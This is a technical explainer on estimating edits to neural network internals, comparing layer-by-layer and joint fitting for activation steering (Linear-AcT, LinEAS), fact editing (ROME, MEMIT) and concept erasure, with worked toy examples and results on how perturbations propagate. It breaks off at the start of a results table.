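# Local versus global estimation of edits to deep network internals

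## What is an edit to a network's internals, and what makes its estimation local or global?

An edit to a deep neural network is a deliberate change to the numbers inside it after training. These numbers can be weights, which stay the same from one input to the next, or activations, which the network computes afresh for each input. Retraining the whole network does not count as an edit. Edits are appealing mostly because they need far less data and computing time than retraining. A company that wants its chatbot to be less rude, or to know the name of a new prime minister, can often make progress with a few dozen or a few hundred example sentences.

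The change itself still has to be estimated from data. Deep networks often have dozens of layers, and many methods edit several of them. Local estimation treats each layer separately, finding the change that gives the right activations there before moving to the next. Global estimation fits the edits at all chosen layers together, so that the fit of an early edit accounts for its effect on later layers. Local estimation is simpler and faster, but edits that look right at each layer may fail in combination, or may work on the fitting data and fail on other text.

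### Layers, activations and backpropagation

Each layer of a network transforms a vector (a list of numbers) into another vector and passes it to the next layer. This output is the layer's activation for the given input. The layers after an edited layer are its downstream layers.

Most of the work on edits concerns the transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, describe these vectors as a residual stream: a running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. A layer makes two additions. Its attention block moves information between token positions. Its feed-forward block, also called an MLP, works on each position separately and often does the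 recall of facts. Writing h_ℓ for the stream after layer ℓ, and h′_ℓ for the stream once attention has made its addition:

h′_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1})

h_ℓ = h′_ℓ + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

The stream at layer 20 is the input embedding plus everything forty blocks have added to it. (This leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step that, for a fixed input, acts roughly like multiplication by one number.) The feed-forward block has the form W₂σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂, where σ is a simple nonlinear function. The best-known fact-editing methods rewrite the second matrix, W₂.

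Backpropagation, the procedure behind ordinary training, runs an input forward through the network, computes a loss (a single number for how wrong the result is), then works backward from the loss through the layers with the chain rule of calculus. This produces a gradient, which shows how the loss would change if any one adjustable number moved slightly. Gradient descent moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. The direction in which information travels is important for edits. A forward pass brings layer 10 the effects of layers 1 to 9, but only a backward pass or trial and error can show how a change at layer 10 affects layers 11 and up.

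The notation here follows Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, the paper that introduced a steering method called LinEAS. Choose L places in the network to edit. They cut the network into L + 1 pieces, and the output for an input x is

o = f_{L+1} ∘ f_L ∘ … ∘ f_1(x),

where ∘ means "applied to the result of". The edited network slips a map T_ℓ in after each piece:

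o = f_{L+1} ∘ T_L ∘ f_L ∘ … ∘ T_1 ∘ f_1(x).

The layers f_ℓ stay frozen. Each T_ℓ maps a vector to another of the same size, and in a layer without an edit T_ℓ is the identity. LinEAS uses the simple map T_ℓ(z) = ω_ℓ ⊙ z + b_ℓ, which scales and shifts each coordinate separately. For an edit to the weights, T_ℓ ∘ f_ℓ is the rewritten layer. An activation edit can sometimes be turned into a weight edit. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) points out that a fixed scale and shift can be merged into a neighbouring linear layer, after which the steered model needs no extra computation.

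### Steering, model editing and erasure

Steering shifts a model's activations while it runs, to change its behaviour in some general way. For example, to make a chatbot less rude, one can record its activations on a batch of toxic sentences and a batch of harmless ones, compute how the two sets of activations differ, and shift the activations toward the harmless set whenever the model generates text.

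Model editing changes particular facts a model has learned, usually by changing its weights. After an election, for example, the edited model should name the new prime minister however the question is worded, and it should get the consequences right, such as who now lives in the official residence. *SAKE* (2025) reports that existing methods tend to be fragile to changes of context and to fail on logical implications of the edited fact.

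Erasure removes a concept, or a whole body of knowledge, so that the network can no longer use it. *LEACE* (2023) presents an erasure method of the same name and tests it on a program that guesses someone's profession from a short biography and should ignore gender. Erasing gender from the last layer of BERT, an older language model, lowered accuracy at guessing professions from 79.3% to 77.3%. A measure of the difference in how well the classifier recognised men's and women's professions fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

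### Three choices behind the word "local"

People call a method local because it edits one layer, because it measures error only at the layer it edits, or because it fits the layers one at a time. These are separate choices, so a method can be local in one sense and global in another.

The number of layers is easy to specify, but the layers must also be chosen. *Deployable Per-Instance Multi-Layer Activation Steering for Large Language Models* (2026) scores each of a model's 32 layers by how much steering at that layer alone helps, then takes the top few. It notes that the best individual layers need not form the best set. Finding the best set of three requires comparing all 4,960 triples, and the search for sets of four or five is only partial.

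Estimation methods also differ in the scope of the loss, meaning where the fit measures errors. A loss at the edited layer compares the activation there with a target activation and does not measure downstream effects. A wider scope sums errors at several layers. The widest puts the loss at the network's output, for instance on the probability of the right answer. Some methods combine scopes by using an output-derived target. They run gradient descent on a loss at the output to find a good activation for one layer, then write that activation into the weights with a separate fit whose loss is at the edited layer.

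The last choice concerns how the edits at different layers depend on each other while someone is estimating them.

- In an independent fit, each T_ℓ comes from activations of the unedited network, f_ℓ ∘ … ∘ f_1(x). All the edits then go in at once.
- In a sequential fit, the edits come in layer order, and T_ℓ comes from activations that the earlier edits have already changed, f_ℓ ∘ T_{ℓ−1} ∘ f_{ℓ−1} ∘ … ∘ T_1 ∘ f_1(x).
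- In a joint fit, one optimization adjusts T_1 to T_L together, so each edit also answers for its effect on later layers.

As a toy example, suppose each layer outputs a single number. Layer 1 outputs 2 on rude text and 6 on polite text, and layer 2 halves its input, so it outputs 1 and 3. The goal is to make rude text produce the same values as polite text. An independent fit adds 4 after layer 1 and 2 after layer 2. Each edit is correct on its own, but when both are applied, the first raises 2 to 6, layer 2 halves that to 3, and the second edit raises it to 5, overshooting the target of 3. A sequential fit adds 4 after layer 1, then re-measures layer 2's output with that edit in place. The output is already 3, so the fit adds nothing there.

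If a joint fit's loss counts only the result after layer 2, plus a small penalty on the size of the shifts, the fit will make nearly the whole change at layer 2, where a shift of about 2 has the same effect as a shift of 4 at layer 1. A sequential fit can't find that solution because it sets the shift at layer 1 first, without using any information about layer 2.

Linear-AcT is the steering method of Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues. Concept scrubbing is the procedure in *LEACE* for erasing a concept at every layer. ROME and MEMIT are widely used methods for editing facts. Difference-of-means steering adds the average activation on desired text minus the average on undesired text.

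| Method | Layers | Scope of the loss | Fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Difference-of-means steering at one layer | one | edited layer | single edit |
| Linear-AcT | many | each edited layer, separately | sequential |
| LinEAS | many | sum over all edited layers | joint |
| ROME | one | output for the target, edited layer for the weights | single edit |
| MEMIT | several | output for the target, each edited layer for the weights | sequential |
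| Concept scrubbing | all | each edited layer, separately | sequential |
| Fine-tuning of one layer | one | output | single edit |

Fine-tuning one layer is a local edit with global estimation, because it changes only that layer but fits the change to a loss on the network's final output. ROME also edits one layer, but it uses the output only to help choose the target that the edit is fitted to. The loss in LinEAS is a sum of distances between activation distributions at the edited layers. Despite the method's full name, "linear end-to-end activation steering", this loss does not measure the text the model goes on to write.

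A joint fit can also measure its loss at the model's output. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) does this with a multi-layer version of distributed alignment search. Distributed alignment search overwrites part of the activation on one prompt with the matching part from another prompt, and trains the choice of which part to overwrite so that the model gives the answer that fits the second prompt. The multi-layer version trains these choices at several adjacent layers together, and each later overwrite acts on activations that the earlier ones have changed.

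### What each fit costs

An independent fit runs one forward pass per example through the unedited network and records the activations at every layer of interest. It can then solve the layers' problems from these recordings in any order or in parallel. If the solution has a closed form, as an average does, the fit needs no backward passes.

A sequential fit also needs no backward passes, but it can't record all its activations in a single pass. The simple approach reruns the network from the start after each new edit, so the total computation grows with the square of the number of layers. Storing the edited activations of every example and feeding them to the next layer reduces the computation to about one forward pass, but requires much more storage. *LEACE* reports needing up to 500 GB in its experiments, which used about four million tokens to fit the erasure.

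Joint fits take the most compute. Later activations depend on the early maps through all the nonlinear layers in between, so a joint fit generally has no closed-form solution and needs gradient descent. Each step takes a forward and a backward pass through the edited part of the network. LinEAS runs 1,000 such steps, though it needs only one pass in advance to compute the target activations, because they come from the unedited network. Fine-tuning one layer also takes both passes at every step, but the backward pass can stop at the edited layer. ROME and MEMIT use a short run of gradient steps to find each fact's target, then compute the new weights in closed form.

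*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), which has a chapter on LinEAS, reports that estimating a steering edit for a model with seven billion parameters took 30 seconds with Linear-AcT and 500 with LinEAS, using one A100 graphics processor and 32 sentences of each kind. ITI, an older method that trains a separate linear classifier for each place it edits, took 37 seconds. The LinEAS preprint had reported 4 seconds for ITI, 16 for Linear-AcT and 564 for LinEAS. ITI and Linear-AcT swap order between the two sets of measurements, so little can be concluded from the difference between them. LinEAS, which trains its edits jointly, took roughly 17 times as long as Linear-AcT in the first set and 35 times as long in the second, but still under ten minutes.

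### The hypothesis

The case for global estimation, despite the extra resources it needs, rests on a claim in the LinEAS preprint. Rodríguez and colleagues describe earlier steering methods as splitting one optimization problem across layers and fitting each map as if all the other layers were frozen. They say that this creates causal inconsistencies, which fitting in layer order only partly resolves, and they claim that "this suboptimality is to blame for poor generalization". An edit generalizes if it has its intended effect on inputs unlike the ones used to estimate it. The later chapter in *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* says more cautiously that the suboptimality "is hypothesized to limit generalization".

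The criticism applies to sequential fits as well as independent ones. The preprint uses the word "independently" for Linear-AcT too, even though Linear-AcT refits after every layer. Evidence that sequential fits beat independent ones would therefore show that upstream edits matter, but not whether a joint fit is necessary.

The preprint separately hypothesizes that steering needs global estimation to reach its goal without damaging the model's utility, which is how well the edited network still does what it did before. Common measures of utility are perplexity (how badly the model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better) and accuracy on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam. An edit can preserve utility but fail to generalize, or generalize but reduce utility, so evidence for the claim about utility doesn't settle the one about generalization, or vice versa.

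Neither claim is true by construction. Given the same maps and the same loss, the best joint solution can't do worse on the fitting data than a layer-by-layer one, because the layer-by-layer solution is among the candidates. This guarantee doesn't extend to new data, because the extra freedom in a joint fit could lead it to match the quirks of 32 sentences. Something like this seems to happen. When Rodríguez and colleagues ran LinEAS for 10,000 steps instead of 1,000, utility gradually got worse, which they attributed to overfitting.

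The claim also doesn't cover edits to a single layer, because their estimation isn't split across layers. If ROME changes a model's answer about who is prime minister, but the model still places the old one in the official residence, fitting layers separately can't be the reason. Possible reasons include the scope of the loss and the narrow set of prompts used for the edit.

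## How does a change at one layer affect the layers after it?

An edit alters the input of every layer after it, so its final effect depends on whether those layers enlarge the change, pass it on or cancel it. For small changes, the chain rule from calculus covers all of these cases.

### The first-order rule

Write h_k = F_k(h_{k−1}), where F_k is layer k of the unedited network and h_k holds the activations at all token positions. Suppose an edit adds a small vector δ after layer ℓ. The next layer's output then moves by F_{ℓ+1}(h_ℓ + δ) − F_{ℓ+1}(h_ℓ), which is approximately J_{ℓ+1}δ. Here J_{ℓ+1} is the layer's Jacobian, a matrix of local slopes: the entry in row i and column j shows how fast output i rises as input j rises. The following layer multiplies the result by its own Jacobian, and so on up to the last layer, N:

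change at layer N ≈ J_N J_{N−1} … J_{ℓ+1} δ

When several layers are edited, each edit is multiplied by the Jacobians of the layers after it, and to first order the resulting changes to the final layer's output add. In a 32-layer model, an edit after layer 10 passes through 22 Jacobians, and an edit after layer 30 passes through two. The same rule applies to unintended changes, including the rounding errors from quantization (storing weights with fewer bits).

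An early error has more layers in which to grow, but it won't necessarily do so. *AG-REPA* (2026), a paper on audio generation, points out that the product of Jacobians may amplify, preserve or attenuate a change, depending on the change's direction. The Jacobians also depend on the input, so the same edit can grow on one sentence and shrink on another.

In a plain stack of layers, a change could easily die out, because a single layer with slopes near zero in the direction of δ would stop it. Residual connections prevent this. Each block only adds to the stream, so its Jacobian is I + A, where I is the identity matrix (which leaves every vector as it is) and A holds the slopes of what the block writes. For two blocks:

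(I + A₂)(I + A₁)δ = δ + A₁δ + A₂δ + A₂A₁δ

The original change arrives intact, along with each block's response to it and block 2's response to block 1's response. Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, a study of language models as chaotic systems, write out the squared length of the change after one block:

‖δ + Aδ‖² = ‖δ‖² + ‖Aδ‖² + 2 δ·Aδ

If a residual block's response Aδ is at right angles to the change δ, the change gets longer. The change gets shorter only if the response points partly in the opposite direction, so that the cross term 2δ·Aδ is negative enough to outweigh ‖Aδ‖².

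Normalization works differently on changes of length and changes of direction. Before a block reads the stream, a normalization step rescales it to a standard length. RMSNorm, a common version, divides the vector x by S, the root mean square of its entries. Leaving out the learned weights, its Jacobian is

(1/S)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

The bracket removes the component of δ along x and keeps the perpendicular component. Lengthening x therefore doesn't change the block's input, but rotating x changes it in proportion to 1/S. LayerNorm, an older version of this normalization, first subtracts the mean entry and then does much the same.

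The change in length remains in the residual stream, which bypasses the normalization. The stream is now longer, but the next block adds the same vector as before, so that addition makes up a smaller share of the total. The change in length therefore gradually changes the stream's direction too.

Jaca and colleagues also tested the rule on finite changes by moving the embedding of one token in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a small reasoning model, by a range of distances. In the middle layers, the size of the resulting change was proportional to the initial distance raised to the power 0.993 ± 0.007, close to the power of 1 that the first-order rule predicts. So the rule holds well for small changes, but steering edits are often larger.

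### A two-layer example

Suppose again that each layer outputs a single number, and that layer 1's output is 1 lower for the source inputs (the ones an edit should change) than for the target inputs. Layer 2 multiplies its input by *g* = 0.5, so the gap there is 0.5, which the edits need to close. If the fitted edits add *a* to layer 1's output and *b* to layer 2's, the total change at layer 2 is *ga* + *b*. In a residual network, *g* = 0.5 would mean the residual stream carries the whole change forward and the block subtracts half of it.

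Independent fits overshoot, as in the earlier toy example, where they add 1 and then 0.5, for a total of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 = 1.0, twice the intended amount. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) argues that each fit must account for the edits before it. A sequential fit does this, so it adds 1 and then 0.

A joint fit can choose any pair with 0.5a + b = 0.5. One natural choice is the pair with the smallest a² + b², on the assumption that smaller edits do less damage elsewhere. This again puts most of the change at layer 2:

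a = g²/(1 + g²) = 0.2 and b = g/(1 + g²) = 0.4

The squared size is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.2, compared with 1 for the sequential fit.

If we apply the same edits to new inputs, for which g = 1, the gap at layer 1 is still 1, so the needed change at layer 2 becomes 1.

| Fit | Edits at layers 1 and 2 | Squared size | Change at layer 2, old inputs (needed: 0.5) | Change at layer 2, new inputs (needed: 1) |
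| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 1 and 0.5 | 1.25 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Sequential | 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Joint, smallest squared size | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The joint edit has a squared norm four fifths smaller than the sequential edit's, but it generalizes worse. The sequential edit closes the gap between source and target inputs at layer 1, so they enter and leave layer 2 with the same value for any g. The joint edit leaves a gap of 0.8 at layer 1 and adds a constant at layer 2 that compensates for it only when g = 0.5.

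A different kind of new input reverses the result. Suppose the needed change at layer 2 stays at 0.5, but layer 2 now passes on an added shift with a slope of 1. This could happen in a real network because an added vector rarely matches the natural difference between two kinds of text. It may point in directions to which layer 2 is more sensitive. The sequential edit then produces a change of 1, overshooting by 0.5, while the joint edit produces 0.6, overshooting by 0.1.

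If the joint loss also included the gap at layer 1, as the LinEAS loss does, and had no penalty on size, the joint fit would give the sequential solution of 1 and 0. Whether layer-by-layer fitting generalizes worse therefore depends on how slopes and needed changes vary between the fitting data and new data.

### Where changes grow and where they fade

When Jaca and colleagues nudged the embeddings, the resulting change grew rapidly over the first few layers, stayed level through the middle and shrank in the last layers. They interpret the late decline as the model committing to a next token. A replication on Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, showed the same qualitative pattern.

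*Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (Vardhan and Teja, 2026) compares changes to the direction and length of activations in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model. Vardhan and Teja either rotated each activation toward a random perpendicular direction or scaled it up or down, moving it the same distance in both cases. At a distance of 5, which was 20 to 30% of an activation's usual length, the change from rotation grew to 123.8 by the final layer, or 24.8 times its initial size. The change from scaling grew to 38.9, or 7.8 times its initial size.

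These figures overstate the amplification of a single edit, because Vardhan and Teja made a new edit at each of layers 8 to 15. Eight unrelated edits of size 5 add up to about 14 (5 × √8) without any amplification. By layer 15, the changes in length had reached 12.7, slightly less than that, and the changes in direction had reached 35.9. From there to the final layer, with no further edits, they grew by factors of 3.1 and 3.4 respectively. Most of the difference between them therefore arose within the edited layers, and both grew at similar rates afterwards. This fits the argument above, since a change in length becomes partly a change in direction after a few layers.

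Pythia had no late decline, unlike the models that Jaca and colleagues studied. The pushes were also much larger, so either their size or the architecture could explain the difference.

The effect on predictions is harder to explain. At a distance of 1, rotations raised Pythia's loss 42.9 times as much as scaling did. But in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm where Pythia uses LayerNorm, scaling did about five times more damage than rotation at small distances. RMSNorm removes changes of length from a block's input just as LayerNorm does, so the normalization argument isn't enough to predict which kind of change will hurt the output more. Which one does more damage also depends on the measure used. In Pythia, scaling by a distance of 5 lowered accuracy on subject-verb agreement by 20.4 percentage points, while rotation lowered it by 1.6.

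In DeiT-S, a 12-layer vision transformer that classifies images by processing patches in place of words, changes at early layers affected the final representation more than changes at late layers. Cha, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Later Is Better*, shifted every patch's activation in a random direction by 10% of its length, one layer at a time, and measured the relative change in the final representation that the classifier uses. The amplification, which is that change divided by the 10%, averaged 0.60 for the first four layers and 0.25 for the last four. Both averages are below 1, so even the early changes typically shrank in relative terms by the final representation.

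On images corrupted by noise, blur, fog or compression, the early figure rose to between 0.74 and 0.92, while the late one fell slightly. This is direct evidence that g can differ between the inputs used for a fit and the inputs a model receives later. It also suggests that early edits are more sensitive to such differences. Cha and colleagues found the same effect of depth when they made a more structured change, removing 16 patches at a single layer. With each of five removal methods, removing patches at an early layer distorted the output at least six times as much as removing them at a late one.

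Hardware faults appear to show the opposite pattern. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped single bits in the activations of three language models just before the first word of the answer. Accuracy was stable for faults in early and middle layers but dropped for faults in the last three or four. For Phi-3.5-mini on ARC, a set of science questions, accuracy was between 81.26% and 82.21% with faults in the first 29 layers, and between 80.16% and 80.39% with faults in the last three. Huang, Di and Li attribute the difference to self-correction by the later layers, but the correction is far from complete, since the model scores 85.20% without faults.

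The two patterns are compatible because the studies made their changes in different places. Cha and colleagues changed the image patches, but the classifier reads a separate token, so later attention blocks must carry the change to that token. No such block remains at the last layer, so a change there has no effect. Huang and colleagues put their faults at the token position that produces the answer, so a late fault reaches the output almost directly. The effect of an edit therefore depends on both its depth and its token position.

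Huang and colleagues also compared faults in different parts of the last block. Faults did the least harm in matrices that expand the activation to more dimensions, and the most in the feed-forward block's final matrix, which compresses it again. They suggest that expansion averages an error out and compression concentrates it. A simpler factor may be that the compressing matrix writes directly to the residual stream. ROME and MEMIT edit this same matrix, so their changes enter the stream at a sensitive point.

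Some changes fade almost completely in later layers. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) describes turning a narrow part of the stream, closely tied to the next prediction, almost fully away from its original direction at about an eighth of the model's depth. By the second-to-last layer, the direction was back to within 0.19 to 1.72 degrees of the original in seven ordinary models. Recovery was weaker in some mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their weights for each token. The remaining error was 4.30 degrees in Mixtral and 4.70 degrees in GPT-OSS 120B. The error in GPT-OSS 120B rose to about 30 degrees on a more varied set of prompts, so recovery also depends on the input.

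### Self-repair

Later components can also make up for the loss of an earlier one. Researchers first noticed this through ablation, which means finding out what a component does by switching it off or by replacing its output with an average or with its output on another prompt. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that after one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. It also found that late feed-forward blocks lower the score of the model's leading candidate for the next word. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured the effect over a million tokens for individual attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block. The models partly made up for the loss of many heads in later layers.

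In GPT-2 small, some backup heads look unimportant until the main heads they back up are removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked 141 heads by the effect of removing each one alone. This ranking identified eight known backup heads poorly, scoring 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Ranking heads by how much their importance grew after the main heads were removed raised the score to 0.94.

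It would be natural to conclude that the network detects damage and switches on a spare. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied four models of seven to nine billion parameters as the models judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the signal in these core neurons by a dose λ, where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite verdict. They then measured how much each later component contributed to the correct verdict, and found approximately a straight line:

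contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part that doesn't depend on the core, and γ is a fixed slope. A component with negative γ is a counterweight, meaning it opposes the core in the intact model. Weakening the core also weakens this opposition, which looks like repair. For example, a component with own = 1 and γ = −1 contributes 0 in the intact model, so it looks idle, but it contributes 1 when the core's signal is gone. This could explain why the backups in GPT-2 are hard to find in the intact model.

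Of 81 later components, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at half doses with a typical error of 9% of the component's range. Renormalization explained at most 4.5% of the effect, although *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* had attributed part of the repair to it. The proportion of counterweights may differ elsewhere, because the evidence comes mainly from one task with a one-word answer, and Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose weights relate to words for truth and falsehood. Within these limits, self-repair follows the first-order rule with a negative slope.

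Such opposition is also common in ordinary processing. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the stream over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, each layer's contribution tended to partly oppose the previous layer's, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite directions, 0 unrelated ones). When they scaled one layer's contribution up or down, the next layer's correction changed roughly in proportion. The next layer corrected some directions almost one for one and reinforced a smaller set. GPT-2 and Phi models did not show the pattern.

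Patrawala and colleagues suggest that this is one reason why steering often needs very strong shifts. It also means that a loss at the edited layer doesn't show whether the next layer will cancel or reinforce a direction. A sequential fit measures the result at the next edited layer and can add more there. But neither a sequential fit nor a joint fit whose loss stops at the edited layers accounts for what happens after the last edited layer. Only a loss further downstream does.

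### Random changes and fitted edits

Most of the perturbations above were random, but an edit's direction comes from data. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, compared random directions with directions derived from data. They rotated an activation at layer 2 toward a chosen direction by increasing angles and measured the effect at the second-to-last layer. Small rotations had almost no effect, a range they call an activation plateau, but beyond a certain angle the effect rose steeply. For most prompts in Gemma-2-9B, difference-of-means directions for wealth and gender had more effect than random directions at every angle.

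Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also turned activations toward mixtures of two directions. For random directions, a mixture had the same effect as either direction alone, after adjusting for the sensitivity of each. Mixtures of fitted directions needed a larger turn to have that effect, and this held in six models. The exponent they use to summarize the difference is about 2.3 for fitted directions and 2.0 for random ones. By their formula, an exponent of 2.3 means that an even mixture needs a turn only about 5% larger, so the difference between fitted and random directions is consistent but small. One explanation is that later layers filter out noise while letting meaningful signals through. They add that the plateaus may instead reflect a general robustness from training, or a tendency to return unusual activations to the range the network normally produces.

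A test with random noise can also underestimate the effect of an edit of the same length. Sparse autoencoders approximate an activation as a sum of a few interpretable directions. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) recounts a finding that their approximation errors changed a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Later work found that these errors were not unusually harmful compared with changes more realistic than random noise.

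Fitted edits can fade as well. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added concept vectors to one of several sentences in a prompt for Llama-3.1-8B. The change along the added direction decayed exponentially over later layers, and the residual stream turned back toward its original direction. But when they asked the model which of five sentences carried the vector, the right answer became easier to read from the stream with depth. Accuracy rose from 28% at layer 4 to 72% at layer 20. Attention had carried information about the edit to another token position, which would be missed by measuring only how much of the original vector remains.

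*CircuitSteer* (2026) adds vectors at several successive layers to keep the residual stream from returning to its unsteered path. Resistance to steering can also build up as the model generates an answer. Adding vectors at several layers makes sense when changes fade in later layers, but when changes persist, separately computed vectors can overshoot, as in the two-layer example. A single strength setting for all layers can't correct how much each layer contributes.

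The example also oversimplifies by assuming that each layer needs one specific change. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained steering vectors at different layers to improve a model's reasoning, and most layers gave similar results. Yet the change that an early vector caused at a later layer did not simply match the vector trained for that later layer. Different internal changes can produce similarly good behaviour, so a change that differs from a later layer's own target isn't necessarily an error.

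These results suggest that the kind of estimation error matters more than its size. With few example sentences, part of a fitted vector is sampling noise spread over thousands of dimensions, and later layers may dampen much of it. If the polite examples are also longer or more formal than the rude ones, the vector will partly represent length or formality, and later layers are likely to respond to that. Refitting after each layer wouldn't remove this error, because every fit would use the same sentences.

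## How is steering fitted one layer at a time, and what does refitting after each layer gain?

Contrastive activation addition (CAA) is a form of difference-of-means steering that works from pairs of texts, such as the same question with a rude answer and with a polite one. For each of n pairs, it records both activations at one layer for the last token, and then averages the differences:

v = (1/n) Σᵢ (bᵢ − aᵢ) = m_b − m_a

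Here aᵢ is the activation for the rude text in pair i, bᵢ is the activation for the polite one, and m_a and m_b are the averages. The second equality shows that the pairing doesn't affect the fit. Pairs are still useful because they keep the topics behind the two averages similar. According to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026), CAA adds the vector at every token position as the model generates text. Its predecessor, ActAdd, used a single pair and added the resulting vector at one position.

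Inference-time intervention (ITI) works on attention heads instead of whole layers. It trains a linear classifier on each head's output to tell true answers from false ones, then shifts the outputs of the heads whose classifiers perform best. The shift can follow the difference between a head's mean outputs for true and false answers, or the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

These two directions can differ a lot. If the activations for both kinds of text are normally distributed with the same covariance matrix Σ, the best direction for telling them apart is Σ⁻¹(m_b − m_a), which gives less weight to directions in which activations vary widely within each kind of text. But the direction that best separates two kinds of text isn't necessarily the one that best changes the model's behaviour. *TOPOSTEER* (Nguyen, Gutiérrez-del-Pozo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on choosing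 which layers to steer, cites evidence that mean differences steer better than classifier directions.

The developer uses information about downstream layers only when choosing a layer and a strength, by trying several and checking the model's output. The best layer depends strongly on the concept. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) points out that tests at one fixed layer can make steering look unreliable even when another layer would have worked well. Developers can also search over token positions. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* describes computing a mean difference for each position after the instruction and keeping the one that works best on validation prompts.

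### Linear-AcT: a line through sorted values

Adding a constant to activations can correct their mean but not their spread. Rodríguez and colleagues, who introduced Linear-AcT, found that individual neurons (here, single coordinates of an activation) in the two-billion-parameter model Gemma2-2B had different standard deviations on toxic and non-toxic sentences. Linear-AcT therefore fits a line for each neuron, T(a) = ωa + β.

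Linear-AcT first averages each sentence's activations over its tokens, which gives one number per neuron for each sentence. The toxic sentences provide the source values and the non-toxic ones the target values, with no natural pairing between them. For each neuron, Linear-AcT sorts both lists and pairs the smallest source value with the smallest target value, and so on up the lists. In one dimension, this pairing minimizes the total squared distance. It is a simple case of optimal transport, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another while moving values as little as possible.

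The line then comes from ordinary least squares. Writing a₍ᵢ₎ and b₍ᵢ₎ for the sorted values, the fit minimizes

S = Σᵢ (b₍ᵢ₎ − ωa₍ᵢ₎ − β)²

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives β = m_b − ωm_a, so the line passes through the two means. Now write ãᵢ and b̃ᵢ for the sorted values minus their means, and substitute:

S = Σᵢ (b̃ᵢ − ωãᵢ)²

dS/dω = −2 Σᵢ ãᵢ(b̃ᵢ − ωãᵢ) = 0

ω = Σᵢ ãᵢb̃ᵢ / Σᵢ ãᵢ²

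The denominator is the sum of squares of the source values. The paper's formula has the target's, Σᵢ b̃ᵢ², which gives the slope for predicting source values from target values. This is probably a misprint, since the same definition describes ω and β as the minimizers of S.

Suppose, for example, that a neuron has values 1, 2 and 3 on toxic sentences and 4, 6 and 8 on non-toxic ones. The centred values are −1, 0, 1 and −2, 0, 2, so ω = 4/2 = 2 and β = 6 − 2 × 2 = 2. This line maps 1, 2 and 3 to 4, 6 and 8, as it should. The printed formula gives ω = 4/8 = 0.5 and β = 5, which maps them to 5.5, 6 and 6.5. These values have the right average, but their spread is half the original when it should be double.

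Mean shift is the special case in which ω = 1. The intercept is then m_b − m_a, and the three values become 5, 6 and 7. Rodríguez and colleagues call this version Mean-AcT. CAA and the mean-difference version of ITI make the same kind of edit. The classifier version of ITI does too, but it takes its shift from the classifier.

Linear-AcT has a strength setting λ between 0 and 1 that mixes a neuron's old value a with its new value T(a), giving (1 − λ)a + λT(a), so λ = 1 applies the whole fitted change. When removing a behaviour, the method also leaves a neuron unchanged if its value falls outside the range of the source data, where the fitted line is least reliable.

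Linear-AcT is even more local than layer-by-layer fitting, because it also fits each neuron separately. Even if every neuron ends up with the right distribution of values, the combinations of values across neurons may still differ from those on non-toxic text. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge this simplification, which they made to save computation and memory.

### What the sequential procedure does

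Linear-AcT fits its lines sequentially: it fits them at one edited place, applies them, runs the changed activations on to the next place and fits new lines there. By Rodríguez and colleagues' count, collecting activations this way takes about twice as much computation as it does for an independent fit, because each layer needs one pass to fit the lines and another to produce the changed activations.

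One detail is important. In the paper's definition, the target sentences pass through the earlier edits as well. Suppose the first edit is a mean shift that adds s to everything, and the next layer multiplies its input by g. The gap between the two averages at the next layer is then

g(m_b + s) − g(m_a + s) = g(m_b − m_a)

This gap is the same as in the unedited network, so the refit adds the same shift as an independent fit would. In the earlier two-layer example, the sequential fit avoided overshooting only because its target values stayed fixed.

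Refitting can still change the result, because real layers are nonlinear and the restriction to the source range leaves some target values unchanged. But this sequential fit corrects for earlier edits less fully than its description suggests.

### How much refitting gained

Rodríguez and colleagues compared sequential with independent fits on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B. They gave each model 1,000 prompts known to elicit toxic text and used a classifier to label the continuations. Without steering, the classifier labeled 4.08% of Gemma's continuations and 5.80% of Llama's as toxic. Perplexity on Wikipedia was 13.98 for Gemma and 9.06 for Llama.

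| Model and edited place | Map | Toxic %, independent | Toxic %, sequential | Perplexity, independent | Perplexity, sequential |
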